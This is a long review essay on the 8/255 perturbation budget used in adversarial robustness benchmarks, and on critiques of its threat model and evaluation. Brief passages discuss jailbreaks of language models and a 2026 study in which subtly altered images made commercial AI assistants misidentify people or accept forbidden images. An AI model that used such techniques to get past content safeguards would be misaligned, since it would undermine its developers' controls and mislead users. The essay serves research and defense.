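In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They attacked thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, each under the threat model its developers had stated, which was always a norm with a fixed limit, though not always L-infinity. All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than an undefended or ordinary baseline model. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. Such agreement would have been much harder to reach if the developers had claimed only that their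 networks resisted small changes.

The same study found that nearly all thirteen teams had already tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defense, but had designed them badly. No single strategy broke every defense, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work. A leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every entry will therefore sometimes overrate a model, which is why Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. They also admit that excluding defenses they cannot test reliably may bias the ranking, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

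Robustness claims would be just as easy to refute and compare at 6/255 or 10/255 if everyone used that budget. These advantages justify sharing a budget and being reluctant to change it, but they give no reason to think 8/255 was the right choice. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify any norm limit, to test across many budgets, and to try rotations and common image corruptions on any defense that claims general robustness. A paper that adopts 8/255 only because earlier papers did follows their advice on comparison but not these other recommendations.

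### A small problem that remains unsolved

The best networks on the leaderboard still misclassify about a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which first appeared in 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on attacks and defenses has moved from this toy problem, which it never solved, to much harder ones. Their coauthors include Carlini and Tramèr, who helped break the thirteen defenses. The research now focuses on large language models (LLMs), which produce free-form text. The contrast with the toy problem is clearest for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developers meant it to refuse.

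| | Image test at 8/255 | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The wrong class | A "harmful" answer, which people or another model must judge |
| What the attacker may submit | Versions of one photograph within the budget | Any text at all |
| How the attacker searches | By following gradients | Often by hand, because text changes in discrete jumps |
| What the attacker faces | A fixed network with public weights | Often a private system that may change without notice |

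Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe a related difficulty with language models in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Attacks on undefended image networks almost always succeed, so a network that survives them has probably gained something from its defense. Automated attacks on language models often failed even against undefended models, so a high score could mean that the defense was good or only that the attack was weak.

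Rando and colleagues see this history as a reason to keep simple tests. They accept two purposes for research on attacks: finding dangerous flaws in real systems and understanding why models fail. For the second, they recommend formal, narrow problems like the norm-bounded one, where researchers can measure progress and build on earlier results. They argue that if the field cannot make progress on such a problem, it has little hope with a vaguer and larger one.

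The simple problem has also produced explanations. Schmidt and colleagues observed that networks could become highly robust on the CIFAR-10 training images without becoming equally robust on new ones. They then studied a mathematical model with two classes of random points, each scattered around its own centre. With suitable noise, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning one that resists L-infinity changes of size ε takes a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

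$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

where d is the number of input values. No learning method can avoid this, however much computing power it uses. Real photographs are not random points of this kind, but the result fits the leaderboard's large gains from extra training images.

A perfect score also seems possible in principle. If two images from different classes differed by less than 16 steps at every value, some third image would lie within 8 steps of both, and no classifier could give it both labels. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that classes in real datasets are farther apart than this, and show that an accurate and robust classifier must then exist, but they do not show that training on 50,000 photographs can find it.

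Critics can read the same history differently. Rando and colleagues themselves describe the opposing view that newer problems look harder because researchers have finally turned from toy exercises to real security. Critics can also argue that a decade of work on a precisely defined problem did not solve it, so a precise definition is not enough, and that some of that effort might have done more good elsewhere. Schwinn and colleagues likewise blame the lack of progress on a narrow pursuit of better benchmark numbers. But they mainly object to weak testing, and they propose more standard benchmarks and public leaderboards, so their argument only partly supports the critics.

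### What small changes reveal about learning

Some researchers study these perturbations for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Carlini and colleagues note that a network can classify ordinary images more accurately than people, yet do no better than guessing after changes that would not fool a person. They treat robustness as a separate measure of progress towards human abilities. Mądry and colleagues took adversarial examples as a sign that networks do not learn the underlying concepts in a robust way.

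Mangal and colleagues develop this into an idea they call conceptual soundness, meaning that a model bases its decisions on features people would accept as relevant. They imagine a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Dogs and tennis balls often appeared together in the training photographs, but people don't use tennis balls to tell dogs from cats. An adversarial perturbation reveals a similar fault, since a pattern with no meaning to people changes the answer. A small budget is an advantage for finding such faults, because a larger change might alter what the picture shows. It also doesn't matter for this purpose whether a real attacker could make the change.

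If robust networks learn better features, they should also do better at other tasks, but the evidence for this is mixed. Croce and colleagues tested models from their collection and found that those with higher robust accuracy also tended to classify corrupted and newly collected images more accurately. But most of the L-infinity models were underconfident. Their confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, and a simple correction reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. Many were also worse than ordinary networks at recognizing that a picture belonged to none of the ten classes.

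A network could get a perfect score and still make the mistake of relying on tennis balls. The budget lets each colour value change by at most eight steps, which is too little to draw a convincing tennis ball or erase one, so the network could give the same answer to every permitted version of the photograph.

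## The case against the convention

Some critics of the convention object to the 8/255 figure and ask for results at many budgets. Others, mostly concerned with security, object to the test's model of the attacker and ask for threat models based on real systems. A third group objects that the whole field now trains for one fixed target, and asks for tests that defenders cannot prepare for.

### An unexplained number

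In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) found no rigorous justification for the usual budget, which they give as 0.03, and suspected that the choice was purely empirical. Risse and colleagues had also found no rigorous justification three years earlier.

The two searches did turn up the argument that Croce and colleagues give for RobustBench, that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. Liang's team reply that this argument would support other budgets too. If no change of up to 8 steps alters what a picture shows, then no change of up to 4 steps does, because every change allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one. The argument therefore sets only an upper limit on the budget. To place that limit at 8, someone would have to show that slightly larger changes do alter labels, and neither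 search found anyone who had.

The exact budget matters because the smallest change that causes an error varies widely between images. Liang's team searched for this change in 88 CIFAR-10 images, using the L-infinity measure and an adversarially trained network. One standard attack gave an average of 7.6 steps of 1/255, with a median of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 5.6. A budget of 8 steps falls in the middle of this spread, so moving it by two or three would probably change the result for many of the images. The team recommends reporting the smallest change for each image, which they call its robustness radius.

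Liang's team also found a case where a preset budget made a test uninformative. An earlier paper had set a budget of 0.5 on a perceptual distance, which compares two images through a network's internal features. When the team measured 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network failed on every one at a much smaller distance. At 0.5 their attack succeeded on the entire validation set, so the result showed only that the budget was too large for that network.

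Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, make a similar complaint about 8/255 itself, calling it unrealistically strong. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and then tried to detect the altered images with a simple classifier that uses the strength of each spatial frequency in the image. AutoAttack fooled the undefended network every time, but the best version of the detector caught all of AutoAttack's images. About 7% of the images it flagged were unaltered. Two older attacks, which search for the smallest change that succeeds instead of staying within a fixed budget, also fooled the network every time, and the same detector missed 53% and 43% of their images.

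This result depends on an attacker who does not know about the detector. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that Carlini and Wagner had already broken many detectors by designing attacks around them. The convention assumes that the attacker knows the whole defense, so Lorenz's team have shown that 8/255 perturbations are easy to detect under a weaker threat model than the convention's. Their complaint that the budget is too conspicuous is still awkward for supporters of 8/255, since security critics object that the same budget is far too small.

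The dispute continued in July 2026, when Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, described current benchmarks as using a "single, arbitrary" budget. They report that moving away from RobustBench's budgets changes the rank of nearly every defense. They instead take the best robust accuracy that any defense in a collection achieves at each budget, then rank each defense by how far it falls short of that curve over the whole range. This method doesn't require a reference budget, but the ranking depends on which defenses are in the collection and how much weight each part of the curve gets.

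Defenders can answer that a shared number is useful even if nobody can derive it, as a speed limit is. Researchers can also report results at other budgets alongside it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), on models that answer questions about pictures, reports its main results at 8/255 but also gives results at 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255, and does not claim that the changes to the pictures are invisible. Still, a shared number doesn't justify calling one network more robust than another without naming the budget, unless the networks rank much the same at other budgets.

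### The wrong attacker

Gilmer, Goodfellow and their coauthors examine the claim that adversarial examples threaten security by asking which attackers the defenses would stop. They classify attackers by the inputs each may submit.

| Type of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways no person can detect | None found |
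| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Pirated sports broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks or sounds real to a person | Disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

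Pirated broadcasts show how much freedom an attacker can have. Suppose someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and an automated system tries to detect and shut down copies by comparing streams with the original. The pirate can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that pirates already do this. Viewers will notice, but they want the free stream and will accept any change that leaves the match watchable. Cropping, like rotation, falls far outside the budget, so a good score at 8/255 does not guarantee that the system will catch a cropped stream.

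The convention comes closest to the first row of the table. Gilmer's team looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling case. A subtle attack can be easier to deny or slower to discover, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually try an obvious one or start from another picture.

They then go through the examples that defense papers use as motivation. The most common is a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, since wind blows signs down. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, so that a human reviewer could not read the plate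 either.

An attacker may not need to alter images at all. In what Gilmer's team call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model makes a mistake. Adversarial training can make this easier. An attacker submitting random test pictures would need about eight attempts on average to find an error in the Mądry group's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 21 for an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

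Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors on this point, and the paper prints his view separately. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The one-step gradient attack produces only one altered version of each image, a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, yet it fools most undefended networks. He would choose between ordinary and robust accuracy by estimating how often attacks occur where the model is used.

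Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn that idea into a cost model. A simple version, with actual robust accuracy put in, shows what the convention's scores mean for a buyer. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, z the accuracy on ordinary inputs that the robust model gives up, and R its robust accuracy. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that an error caused by an attack costs k times as much as any other. Choosing the robust model saves kpR on attacked inputs and loses (1 − p)z on the rest, so it pays when

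$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{z}{kR}.$$

The Mądry group's network loses about 8 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, more than 15% of inputs would have to be attacks for the network to be worth using. If an attack costs ten times as much, the figure falls to about 2%. Raff's team note that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. They still advise most companies against robust models, because attacks are rare or can be stopped more cheaply by changes elsewhere in the system.

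Progress on the leaderboard has weakened this part of the objection. If errors on clean and attacked inputs count equally, the top entry would make fewer errors overall than the same ordinary network once attacks made up about 2% of inputs. The comparison favors the top entry, which is much larger and was built years later, and an ordinary network of that size would probably be more accurate too. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within 8/255, which Gilmer's team doubt.

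### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The team also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system looks for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small group of the others, the team found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

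Attackers also face more than one model. Apruzzese's team describe Facebook's spam defenses as four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks that depend on sending many trial inputs, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries.

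The team partly acknowledge the limits of this evidence, writing that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page that a gradient attack had made the detector accept with high confidence. The evidence also comes from phishing and spam, not photographs. Later papers have repeated the conclusion more often than they have tested it. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese's team for the claim that no case has been confirmed.

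*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) is the best reply from people who work on small perturbations. It concedes that adversarial examples had mostly been a "theoretical curiosity" but describes a use for subtle changes. People now ask AI assistants whether a news photograph is genuine or which product to buy, and they assume the assistant sees the same picture they do. An attacker can alter the picture slightly so that the assistant gives a confident, honest answer about something else. The team fooled commercial assistants from several companies by using PGD on publicly available image models. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or accept forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

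Here a visible change would warn the victim, so it is now debatable whether the first row of the Gilmer team's table is empty. But the case fits their third row better. The user never sees the original picture, so the altered one only has to look ordinary, which allows larger changes than being indistinguishable from a particular original. The attacker also chooses the picture and has no access to the model's parameters. Zhang's team showed that attackers could do this, but did not report criminals doing it. Their work makes small perturbations a practical security problem again, but random CIFAR-10 photographs with a limit of 8/255 are still not a good model of that problem.

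Gilmer and colleagues had suggested that researchers could either study attackers modelled on real systems or present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. The second option removes much of the conflict, since the convention's defenders already call it a simplified problem. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such basic research may have security uses later, and the attacks on AI assistants partly support him. The objection still applies to papers that cite dangers to cars or banks and then offer a score at 8/255 as evidence of protection.

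### Training for the threshold

The third complaint would apply even if 8/255 were a well-chosen number. An image counts fully toward robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly under every change of up to 8 steps, and it counts no more if the network also withstands changes of up to 20. Risse and colleagues warn that training could therefore move a network's decision boundaries, the places where its answer changes, to just beyond the threshold.

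Suppose that the smallest changes that fool network A on five images are 3, 6, 14, 20 and 25 steps of 1/255, and that those for network B are 9, 9, 10, 10 and 11. At a budget of 8 steps, A scores 60% and B scores 100%. At a budget of 12, A still scores 60% and B scores zero. B would rank far above A on a leaderboard at 8/255, although a slightly stronger attacker would defeat it on every image.

Adversarial training could produce a network like B because its attack never exceeds the budget, so a mistake at 9 steps adds nothing directly to the training loss. If the network cannot make every image safer at once, it lowers its loss by letting the distance to the nearest mistake shrink on well-protected images while increasing it past 8 steps on others. The usual loss partly counteracts this because it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident at the edge of the budget, and a confident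 network is likely to stay correct a little farther out. The size of this effect has to be measured. Risse's team saw robustness curves bend near the training budget on two simpler datasets but not on CIFAR-10, and they call the bend only a possible sign of overfitting.

AutoAttack was built to expose the poorly tested defenses that Schwinn and colleagues complain about, which a stronger attack can do at the same budget. But no attack limited to 8/255 can show that a network fails at 9/255.

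Defenses may also be fitted to the kind of change the test allows. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow's group had originally meant norm-bounded perturbations as an easily evaluated toy problem, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best methods trained directly on norm-bounded perturbations, and the gains did not seem to carry over. Gilmer's team tested this with the Mądry group's network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. When they altered the background freely but left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also made the network misclassify it, after a median of six tries. They weren't surprised, since the network's developers had never claimed that it would resist such changes. The experiment shows that the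 network's robustness was narrow, but it doesn't show that the decision boundary lay just past the threshold, and it used digits instead of CIFAR-10.

Defenders have two good answers. First, any measure used to decide which papers succeed becomes a target, including a summary of a whole robustness curve, so the problem isn't unique to 8/255. Second, Croce and colleagues list benefits of norm-bounded robustness that nobody would expect from a network that had only learned to pass the test. In the work they cite, it helped with adapting networks to new tasks, explaining their decisions and resisting perturbations not used in training.

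Gilmer's team suggest a remedy that still gives defenders a fixed training problem. Researchers would agree on several families of changes that preserve a picture's content, and defenders would train without seeing some of them. The held-out families would serve the same purpose as unseen photographs in an ordinary accuracy test. Defenders would gradually learn what those families were, so someone would have to replace them periodically.

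### What experiments can settle

Whether research on small perturbations should count as security work depends partly on what one wants from it. But the two sides also expect different results on five questions that experiments can answer:

- **Other budgets.** If networks keep roughly the same order at 4/255 and 16/255 as at 8/255, the lack of a reason for the number does little harm. If the order changes, a ranking at one budget misleads anyone who cares about another.
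- **Human perception.** The convention assumes that changes within the budget leave the picture's meaning intact. Critics add that many changes people would barely notice, such as moving the picture by one pixel, lie far outside it.
- **Other norms.** A network trained against small changes to every pixel may or may not withstand large changes to a few.
- **Structured changes.** The critics expect robustness at 8/255 to give little protection against rotations, shifts and changes of colour.
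- **Unforeseen attacks.** Defenders hope that a higher score also means better resistance to attacks that nobody used in training. The critics expect the gains to stay close to what the network was trained for.

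## Whether robustness holds at smaller and larger budgets

A network's score at 8/255 only loosely limits what it could score at other budgets. True robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows, but it can fall at any rate. The leaderboard's top entry scores 73.71% at 8/255, and its score at 16/255 could be anywhere from 0% to 73.71%.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the result for every budget instead of picking one. For a classifier f, an image x and its true label y, their robustness curve is

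$$R_f(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x') \ne y\big).$$

This is the share of images that some change within the budget makes the classifier get wrong, or 1 minus the robust accuracy.

Two such curves can cross more than once. Suppose that two networks classify the same five images. The smallest change that fools network A is 3 steps of 1/255 for the first image and 9 steps for each of the other four. For network B the distances are 7, 7, 14, 20 and 20 steps. Their robust accuracies are then:

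| Budget in steps | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network B | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

A leads 80% to 60% at the standard budget of 8/255 but trails 0% to 60% at 12/255. It also trails at 5/255, and leads only in the narrow range from 7/255 to 9/255.

### How often the order can change

Risse and colleagues proved that such reversals can happen at any budgets one cares to name. Take two finite sets of positive budgets, T₁ and T₂, with no budget in common. There is always a set of data and a pair of classifiers, c₁ and c₂, such that

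$$R_{c_1}(t) < R_{c_2}(t)\ \text{ for all } t \in T_1, \qquad R_{c_1}(t) > R_{c_2}(t)\ \text{ for all } t \in T_2.$$

Single-number inputs are enough for the proof. For example, let T₁ contain 4 and 16 and let T₂ contain 8. Classifier c₁ assigns class 1 to every number from 0 upwards, and c₂ does so from 100 upwards. Suppose 40% of the data is at −6 and belongs to class 0, and the rest belongs to class 1, with 20% of the data at 103 and 40% at 112. Both classifiers are correct on all unaltered inputs.

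At a budget of 4, an attacker can push only the inputs at 103 across a boundary, so c₂ has 20% errors and c₁ has none. At 8, the inputs at −6 can cross c₁'s boundary, which raises its errors to 40%, more than c₂'s 20%. At 16, the inputs at 112 can also cross c₂'s boundary, which raises its errors to 60% and makes c₁ the more robust classifier again. Adding more groups of points could reverse the ranking any number of times.

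If one network is more robust than another at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, it is therefore not guaranteed to be more robust at 6/255 or 12/255. But the theorem allows the data to be constructed to produce such reversals, so it doesn't establish how often they occur between real networks on photographs.

Risse's group looked for reversals in five CIFAR-10 networks from earlier work. One had ordinary training and one had adversarial training. A third, KW, used a method that trains for provable robustness. The last two used a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, which one of them combined with adversarial training (MMR+AT) and the other applied to two norms at once (MMR-UNIV). These are their error rates under attack:

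| Budget | Ordinary | Adversarial training | KW | MMR+AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the five at 1/255 and the worst of the four defended ones at 8/255. But at 8/255, two of the defended networks have error rates slightly above 90%, the rate a program would get by giving the same answer for every picture, so the order between those two means nothing. The reversal between adversarial training and KW at 4/255 is more convincing, since both networks still classify many images correctly.

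These networks are also very different from the ones on the leaderboard. Each has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and the MMR+AT network was trained for a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard one. The attack was PGD with a software library's default settings.

A comparison of full-size networks gives the opposite result. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained with KW's technique for 2/255 and one trained with PGD for 8/255. Against a repeated gradient attack at 8/255, the KW network kept 34.3% accuracy and the PGD network kept 48.3%. The small networks show that curves can cross on real photographs, but they are poor evidence about which training method is better at 8/255.

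### What happens past the training budget

Some critics suspect that training fits a network to its threshold. If so, robustness should end just beyond the training budget. Kurakin's group had found on ImageNet that networks trained at a single budget became robust only at that budget. This is probably because their one-step attack always used the whole budget, so a network trained at 8/255 was never trained on changes of 4/255. PGD can produce changes of any size up to the budget, and when Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks at smaller budgets, accuracy was always at least as high as at the training budget.

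The MNIST network, trained on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply at budgets slightly above that. In a sample of 10,000 digits, Risse's group found that any two from different classes differed by at least 0.88 at some pixel. Changes of nearly 0.44 per pixel therefore cannot make digits from two classes identical, and a classifier could withstand such changes on the whole sample. The drop just past 0.3 must come from the network and its training.

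Risse's group saw milder bends near 0.1 in the curves for two networks trained at 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The curve for a German traffic-sign network trained at 4/255 had no such bend.

The most useful figures for CIFAR-10 come from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which tested 32 networks at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. A network counted as robust on an image only if it withstood ten PGD attacks computed on it and 310 computed on the other networks. The table gives the accuracy of six of the networks in percent.

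| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 7.01 | 1.54 |
| PGD at 24/255 | 10.90 | 10.60 | 10.34 | 10.11 | 10.00 | 9.69 | 8.68 |
| PGD, raised gradually to 24/255 | 58.36 | 49.05 | 41.13 | 32.10 | 23.76 | 9.66 | 3.11 |
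| MMA, up to 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 4.77 | 0.81 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 3.57 | 0.69 |

The accuracy of the network in the first row falls about as steeply before its training budget of 8/255 as after it, dropping 21 points between 4/255 and 8/255 and 20 points between 8/255 and 12/255. It still loses robustness quickly, going from 46% accuracy at 8/255 to 12% at 16/255.

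Ding's group also found that adversarial training can make easy images robust well beyond the training budget while leaving many hard ones vulnerable, rather than moving all images just past the threshold. They followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images as a network was trained with PGD, this time in the L2 norm with a budget of 2.5. Some images ended up safe well beyond 2.5, while 37.8% could still be fooled by a change smaller than 0.05.

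Their method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), tries to correct this by giving each image its own budget. At each update, it looks for the smallest change to an image that fools the current network, then trains on the image with that change. It stops trying to increase the size of this change once it passes a set limit, and it trains on misclassified images unaltered. In the same L2 experiment, a change below 0.05 could fool the MMA-trained network on only 20.4% of the images.

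### Crossings among stronger networks

The first two rows of the table show that two networks can score almost the same at one budget and very differently at others. The networks trained at 8/255 and 16/255 are less than half a point apart at the standard budget of 8/255, which is almost exactly where their curves cross. The first leads by almost ten points at 4/255, and the second leads by more than ten at 16/255.

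The two networks also tie for different reasons. The first classifies 85% of unaltered images correctly and keeps 55% of those correct answers at 8/255. The second classifies only 69% correctly but keeps 67% of them. The first would suit someone who expects few attacks and the second someone who expects large changes, but they count as equals under the 8/255 convention.

A crossing between two curves can also matter very little. TRADES leads the MMA network by 5.7 points at 8/255 and trails it from 16/255 on, but never by more than two points. Both scores date from before AutoAttack, which might lower them by different amounts. Dong and colleagues report another reversal, between TRADES and the PGD-trained network. TRADES was ahead at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). They conclude that researchers should report whole curves. But Ding's group had already reduced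 what is probably the same TRADES network to 0.69% accuracy at 32/255, so a lead over it at 38/255 matters very little against a strong attack.

Networks with much higher scores have appeared since then. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify each image. One of these attacks adapts PGD by adjusting the budget during the search, shrinking it towards the smallest change found so far after each success and expanding it after each failure. The robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose smallest change exceeds that budget, so a single run produces the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Like any attack-based score, the curve is only an upper bound on true robustness.

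Testing a network at every budget now takes an amount of computation comparable to testing it at one. AutoAttack needed up to 6,691 passes through a network to test it at 8/255. The largest set of attacks that Scionis and colleagues recommend uses 12,000 passes to cover all budgets, and their smallest uses 4,000. On 13 networks not used to choose the attacks, the largest set gave L-infinity scores at the standard budgets that were on average only 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's. Computation is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was in 2020, when Risse and colleagues named it as one and found that 12 of the 22 papers they surveyed gave results at only one budget.

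The best-known figures from the 2026 study are for settings other than the 8/255 L-infinity test. When the team varied the budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the L2 rankings, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two in the L-infinity rankings. The only example the team shows of two networks switching order above a standard L-infinity budget is also on ImageNet. One network leads the other by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but falls behind at a larger budget.

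Their tables still allow a check on CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm. They list each network's accuracy at 8/255 and an index, which is the area under the network's accuracy curve as a percentage of the area under the collection's best-case curve. The area under a network's curve equals the average distance to the nearest error, counting images the network already gets wrong as zero. For the five-image networks A and B, this area would be 7.8 and 13.6 steps, so B would come out well ahead despite being less accurate at 8/255.

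Seventeen of the CIFAR-10 networks keep some accuracy at 8/255. Ranking them by the index instead of by their 8/255 score reverses only four of the 136 possible pairs, and no network moves more than two places. Some of this agreement comes from including networks trained for other norms, which score badly on both measures. All four reversals are among the 11 networks trained for the L-infinity norm, which form 55 pairs.

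Three of the four reversals are among the top five networks. The two leaders at 8/255 score 67.9% and 67.8%, with indexes of 83.8 and 83.7. A network by Gowal's group scores 66.7% but has an index of 87.7. Its curve is lower at 8/255 but encloses a larger area, so it must be higher than the other two at some other budget. Two weaker networks have nearly equal scores, 51.5% and 51.2%, but indexes of 62.5 and 69.3.

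On this evidence, a gap of five or ten points at 8/255 is a fairly good sign that one CIFAR-10 network is more robust than another over the whole range of L-infinity budgets. The one- or two-point gaps that separate new entries at the top of the leaderboard are too small to be a reliable sign of this. The team tested only 1,000 images per network, so a one-point gap in their study is ten images. Even when the 8/255 score and the average over all budgets rank networks in the same order, the order at a particular budget, such as 16/255, can be different.

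### Training for larger budgets

Robustness falls quickly past 8/255, and training at a larger budget can fail to fix this. In the third row of Ding's table, the network trained at 24/255 scores about 10% at every budget, including zero, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Classifiers could in principle do better on CIFAR-10. Among 10,000 of its images, the closest pair with different labels that Risse's group found differed by 0.27, or about 69/255. A model could therefore classify every image in that sample correctly at any budget up to about 34/255, provided no change within the budget alters what an image shows.

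Ding and colleagues trace the failure to the training method. A network makes a mistake once its highest score for any wrong class, minus its score for the right class, reaches zero. For one image, the largest difference an attack can produce might be zero at 3/255 and 5 at 16/255. Training at 16/255 tries to lower the 5. An update may lower it to 4 but also make the difference reach zero at 2/255 instead of 3/255. This improves the training loss but makes the image easier to attack.

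Adversarial training increases an image's distance to the nearest input that the model misclassifies if the training budget equals that distance, because the attack then tests the point where the model's answer changes. A smaller budget raises a lower bound on the distance, while a larger one raises only an upper bound, so the distance itself may stay the same or even shrink. Early in training this distance is small for nearly every image, so a budget of 24/255 is too large for almost all of them.

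The theory suggests starting training with a small budget. Ding's group raised the budget steadily from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the training images, and the network learned. Its accuracy was 58.36% on unaltered images and 23.76% at 16/255, where it scored nearly twice as high as the network trained at 8/255. The same schedule made little difference when the final budget was 8/255 or 16/255, and ordinary PGD training already worked at those budgets.

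In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri and colleagues (2020) also found that adversarial training fails at large budgets when it starts from random weights. They were able to train CIFAR-10 networks at budgets up to about 32/255 by starting from the weights of a network already trained to resist smaller perturbations.

Both remedies help the network learn but still train it to give every altered image its original label. At 16/255, some changes may alter what a person sees, making that label wrong. Addepalli and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* with a method that tries to match the network's predictions to what a person would say about the altered image. They reported higher robust accuracy than TRADES and standard PGD training at 16/255, and an improvement at 8/255 as well.

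Training with large budgets still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In Ding's experiments, raising the PGD training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered that accuracy by 16 points and raised accuracy against 16/255 perturbations by ten points. Compared with PGD training at 8/255, MMA training with a limit of 32/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point and raised it by more than six points at 16/255. MMA's developers think that the method in effect does not require robustness at distances where the network cannot achieve it.

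### When the budget is too large to tell defenses apart

A test can also stop being informative at a large budget. At 32/255, the highest score in Ding's table belongs to the network that failed to learn anything. It scores 8.68% because its answers hardly depend on the picture, while the attacks reduce every working network to about 3% or less.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found the same problem with purifiers, which try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. They computed their attack on one purifier, then used the altered images against eight others that they had no access to. All the purifiers fed the same ordinary classifier, and the 500 test images came from an ImageNet-like collection. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

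| Budget | Most resistant purifier | Least resistant purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 58.0% | 96.2% |
| 8/255 | 97.0% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

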